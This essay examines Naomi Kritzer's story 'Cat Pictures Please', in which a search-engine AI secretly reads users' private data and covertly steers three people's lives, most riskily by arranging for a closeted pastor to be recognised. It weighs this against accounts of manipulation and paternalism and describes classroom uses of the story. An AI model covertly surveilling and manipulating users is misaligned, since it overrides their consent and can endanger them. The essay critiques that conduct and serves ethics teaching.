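Before it offers anyone its matchmaking service, the search-engine AI tries to rearrange three people's lives without asking them. Stacy is depressed, hates her job and shares a flat with someone who never washes the dishes. Bethany is also depressed, and when strangers donate money to help her, she spends it on shoes. Bob is the married, secretly gay pastor of a very conservative church. His life changes the most, and the AI's methods with him are the hardest to defend, so his case is a good test of most of the objections.

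### Reading what nobody meant to show

The AI knows about Bob, who rails against "sodomite marriage" from the pulpit, because it has seen the pornography he watches and the men-seeking-men listings he reads on Craigslist, the classified ads site. In *The AI Computer as Therapist*, an essay that reads the story through the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, Spicer points out that the AI looks through everyone's social media and bank accounts without permission, and that this doesn't trouble it. It treats all users as having signed up by default. Spicer compares this to the way people enter language, which nobody chooses either.

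The comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because nobody can ask a baby whether it would like to learn to speak, but the AI could have asked Bob on his screen whether he wanted help.

A better defence is that a search company holds this data anyway, and that the AI, unlike a blackmailer, keeps it to itself. If reading someone's secrets wrongs them only when another person finds out, the AI could read Bob's history for years without wronging him. That might be enough to excuse what it learns about Stacy. It can't excuse the plan for Bob, because that plan works only if somebody else learns his secret. The AI plans to steer him towards men on Craigslist who might know him, so that he has to stop hiding.

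People also gave up this data to get search results, not to have anyone run their lives. This objection applies less to Kritzer's later AIs, because CheshireCat eventually tells its friends what it is and Abelique's users at least installed it.

### Whether the AI manipulates Bob

Most people would say that the AI manipulates Bob, but the reason depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. They usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A common view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. If that means cutting reason out completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then the AI doesn't manipulate Bob, because he reads the listings, thinks about them and decides whom to meet.

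Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The AI's secret help clearly fits this definition. The encyclopedia's objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative too, though nobody could fail to notice them. But these examples only show that some manipulation is open, and they don't show that secret influence isn't manipulative.

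Alan Strudler's definition fits Bob best. He suggests that a chain of events is manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour only because that person doesn't know about it. If Bob had known that a search engine was picking out men likely to recognise him, he would presumably have closed the browser. Stacy's case is less clear. If she found out that the AI was steering her towards a therapist, she might be alarmed, but she would still have a good reason to phone one. The encyclopedia describes nudges that merely inform people as the least suspect kind, but warns that choosing which facts to show can also be manipulative.

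Steffen's point that search results are never neutral can be used to defend the AI. Supporters of nudges similarly argue that if some influence is unavoidable, it might as well be helpful. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree to one described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, though the two mean the same thing. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level.

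The encyclopedia replies with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones and a rival are both on their way to a job interview. Passengers keep bumping into each other, and Jones uses this as cover to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was bound to happen, but that doesn't excuse Jones. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because Jones is acting for his own benefit. Still, it shows that an intervention isn't harmless just because something would have influenced the person anyway, so the AI's defense has to rest on the good it does.

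In *Kindness Constructed in Technology*, King sees in the story a common fantasy of an AI that improves people's lives "without terrorizing, manipulating, or harming them." But Kritzer told MPR News that all the AI can do is try to manipulate people, which is hard to reconcile with King's view. King's essay also quotes the AI's wish that Bethany would let it "run her life for a week", or even a day, so that it could pay her bills and arrange therapy. The AI does at least wish for her permission, but it never asks for it.

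### Doing it for his own good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism defines it as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent and only for their own good.

Bob certainly hasn't consented. The AI's reason, in a line that Spicer quotes, is that it is sure all the studies show that nobody stops being gay and that men who come out are much happier for it. If the plan succeeds, it will also end Bob's sermons, which is good for other people, but the argument from the studies is about his own happiness.

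It is less obvious whether the AI interferes with Bob's liberty, since he can ignore any listing. The entry calls this condition the hardest to define, but its clear cases include lying and withholding information that a person has a right to have. Bob surely had a right to know that something was choosing possible partners for him because they endangered his secret.

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, explains two arguments against treating people this way. The practical one is that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or at least less good than refusing it altogether. The other is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whether or not things turn out well. Arneson also describes a milder position, soft paternalism, which permits interference only when the person's own choice wasn't substantially voluntary.

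Soft paternalism is the AI's best defence. Untreated depression can keep a person from looking for help she would otherwise want, so a push towards a therapist may serve Stacy's own wishes. Bob is hiding his sexuality under heavy pressure from his church, but pressure doesn't make a decision involuntary, and Bob knows things the studies don't cover, such as what his wife is like and what he stands to lose. Soft paternalism might justify showing him that there are churches where he would be welcome, but it's much harder to justify arranging for someone to recognise him on those grounds.

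Spicer has a deeper worry about the AI's confidence. Lacan warned analysts against wanting a patient's good too much, and thought it a mistake to claim to know what that good was. People can be attached to their troubles, which may even help hold their lives together. Kritzer's AI is baffled that people so rarely act in their own interest. It says it enjoys "Maneki Neko" because everyone in that story does what its AI tells them to. Spicer wonders whether Kritzer's AI sends Stacy and Bethany to therapists because it knows it would be a bad one.

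### Good results and later gratitude

Things go well for Bob. He sleeps with someone who recognises him but keeps his secret, and who talks him into coming out to his wife. He moves to Iowa with the cat, works at a liberal Methodist church, volunteers at a homeless shelter and dates a liberal Lutheran. If he learned about the AI now, he might well be grateful.

Bob's gratitude would count strongly in the AI's favour against the practical argument against paternalism, because it would be good evidence that the AI had helped him. It wouldn't count at all against the autonomy argument, which seems right here. The AI took the risk before anyone knew how Bob would feel, so his gratitude couldn't show that the AI had been entitled to take it. Gratitude is also a poor measure of secret help, because a man whose life the AI had wrecked wouldn't know whom to blame. Bob's wife also had a stake in the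 outcome, but the AI wasn't trying to make her happier.

The AI secretly set up the meeting, but Bob changed his mind because another person talked to him directly and left it to him to come out. That is a reason to think the AI could have tried persuasion first, though a message from a conscious search engine might have frightened him more than any stranger could.

### Plans that backfire, and problems left alone

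Tilton reviewed the story for Locus in January 2015 and called it "amusing" and "lite", but she also stressed "how easily good intentions can backfire". The AI's attempt to help Bob could have backfired because the AI had no control over what the other man would do. A crueller man could have gone straight to the congregation.

The obvious reply is that people who meddle in their friends' lives also make mistakes, and the AI learns from its own. Spicer notes that it turns to the dating service after deciding that its other efforts have been too hit-or-miss. That is sensible after three attempts with mixed results. But a friend with a bad theory about happiness can only try it on a few people, whereas a search engine could apply it to every closeted man who goes online, including those in places where exposure could put them in prison.

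The AI doesn't seem to think about such places. Charlotte Ashley, who reviewed the story in Apex Magazine that same month, liked its "warm, human voice" and "fundamental sense of goodwill". She also found it improbably centred on the United States and faulted Kritzer for ignoring the world's larger problems. The AI does notice that people who say they believe in feeding the hungry may only write a cheque once a year. Their inconsistency puzzles it, but it then chooses to help Stacy, Bob and Bethany.

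One possible but weak reply is that rearranging search results is a better way to find someone a therapist than to end a famine. An AI that can reach everyone could still nudge millions of people to give more. A stronger reply is that readers who accept a secret helper meddling in a pastor's love life might not want it to use the same methods on wars and elections. The second AI in *Chaos on CatNet* gives some idea of what that would be like. A short comic story also needs a few people readers can picture. None of these replies explains why those people couldn't have lived in Lagos or Manila, so Ashley's complaint about the setting stands.

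### Why the AI is kind in the first place

The AI began with a team of programmers at a large corporation in Mountain View, California. It knew as soon as it woke up that it wanted cat pictures, but it didn't know what it was for or what it ought to do. So it went looking for a moral code, which means it already wanted to behave well. Kritzer doesn't explain where that wish came from.

Weeks called the story "the best evidence yet" that nobody need fear the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to rapidly overtake our own. He may have been joking, but the story gives little reason for comfort. Its AI is kind because Kritzer made it kind, and a real mind that arose by accident would have no author to do that.

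The difficulty is more exact in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent mind could therefore understand every moral code ever written and not care about any of them. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't imply that an accidental mind would probably be hostile. Kritzer's AI is compatible with it, since a passion for cat pictures is the sort of arbitrary goal it allows. But if the thesis is right, intelligence alone can't be relied on to produce goodwill.

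A defender of the story could say that the AI grew out of software for working out what people are looking for, so it would naturally inherit an interest in their needs. But it would also be natural for it to inherit an interest in getting them to click on advertisements. The AI's origins make its kindness easier to believe, but they aren't enough reason to count on it.

Weeks's comment also shows that readers can easily treat a story as a forecast. In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (October 2026), the writer Charlie Jane Anders asked the science fiction writer Ted Chiang how to write about sentient machines without encouraging people to think that Silicon Valley is about to build one. Chiang replied that no writer can guarantee being understood, but that it helps to set the story in the distant future, an alternate past or another world. "Cat Pictures Please" lacks that distance, because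 its narrator belongs to a company in Mountain View and talks to the people who use it today. Kritzer published it years before ChatGPT, but Anders now finds that any mention of a fictional AI leads people to ask what it implies about ChatGPT.

### Using the story to teach computing ethics

Computer science teachers have found these disagreements useful. Judy Goldsmith, who teaches at the University of Kentucky, recommended the story at a panel on 6 February 2017, five months before the collection came out. The slides, Kuipers, Nourbhaksh and Goldsmith (2017), in *EAAI ’17 Ethics Panel*, list three issues it raises: privacy, manipulation by machine agents, and the "social parsing" of needs and desires, or working out what people want. Goldsmith favors fiction because textbook case studies have no character development and often have a right answer, while stories involve students emotionally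 but keep the problem at a distance from their own lives. Her summary is kind to the AI, though, because it credits the AI with trying to solve "expressed problems", and Bob hadn't expressed his to anyone who could have asked for help on his behalf.

Three years later, *Science Fiction as an Entry Point for Ethical Frameworks* (Summet and Bates, 2020) provided a full lesson plan for "Cat Pictures Please", one of three stories that each fill a single class of 50 to 75 minutes. Students don't need any ethical theory beforehand. They first describe what the AI wants for Stacy, Bob and Bethany and how it tries to bring that about, then say whether its good intentions make its actions acceptable.

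The next question, the sharpest of the six, asks students to imagine that their parents, or someone else they care about, had been manipulating the information they use for everyday choices in order to make them happy. Students consider how they would feel, and whether they would feel differently if an AI had done it. This puts them in Bob's place, without the narrator's charm. The last two questions are about how far the people who make technology are responsible for harm they never intended, with thalidomide and Facebook as examples.

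Summet and Bates call the story a favourite of students and say that all three have gone well in their classes. They give no measurements, but they list tests that other teachers could use.

There is more evidence about teaching ethics through fiction in general. Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Report*, describe courses at six universities in the United States and Canada that used a textbook containing twelve science fiction stories. They don't mention "Cat Pictures Please", so their findings aren't about this story.

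Most of their students liked the course. At Carleton University in Ottawa, it averaged 4.73 out of 5. At Tulane University in New Orleans, where a class of 150 read one story and part of a chapter, the course materials scored 4.6. At the University of Illinois Chicago, roughly three-quarters of students reported feeling more empathy or compassion for others, but a few complained that the course was "too much like an English class". Many of Goldsmith's own students in Kentucky skipped the textbook chapters and read only the stories. At Simmons University in Boston, students wanted a system that would tell them what was right and wrong, and some found the moral grey areas contrived.

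These results come from course evaluations, students' written reflections and the teachers' impressions. Students who report more empathy after an ethics course know their teacher will be pleased to hear it, and three of the report's six authors also wrote the textbook. None of the six courses had a similar comparison class that used ordinary case studies, and the teachers didn't follow students into their jobs to see whether they built anything differently.
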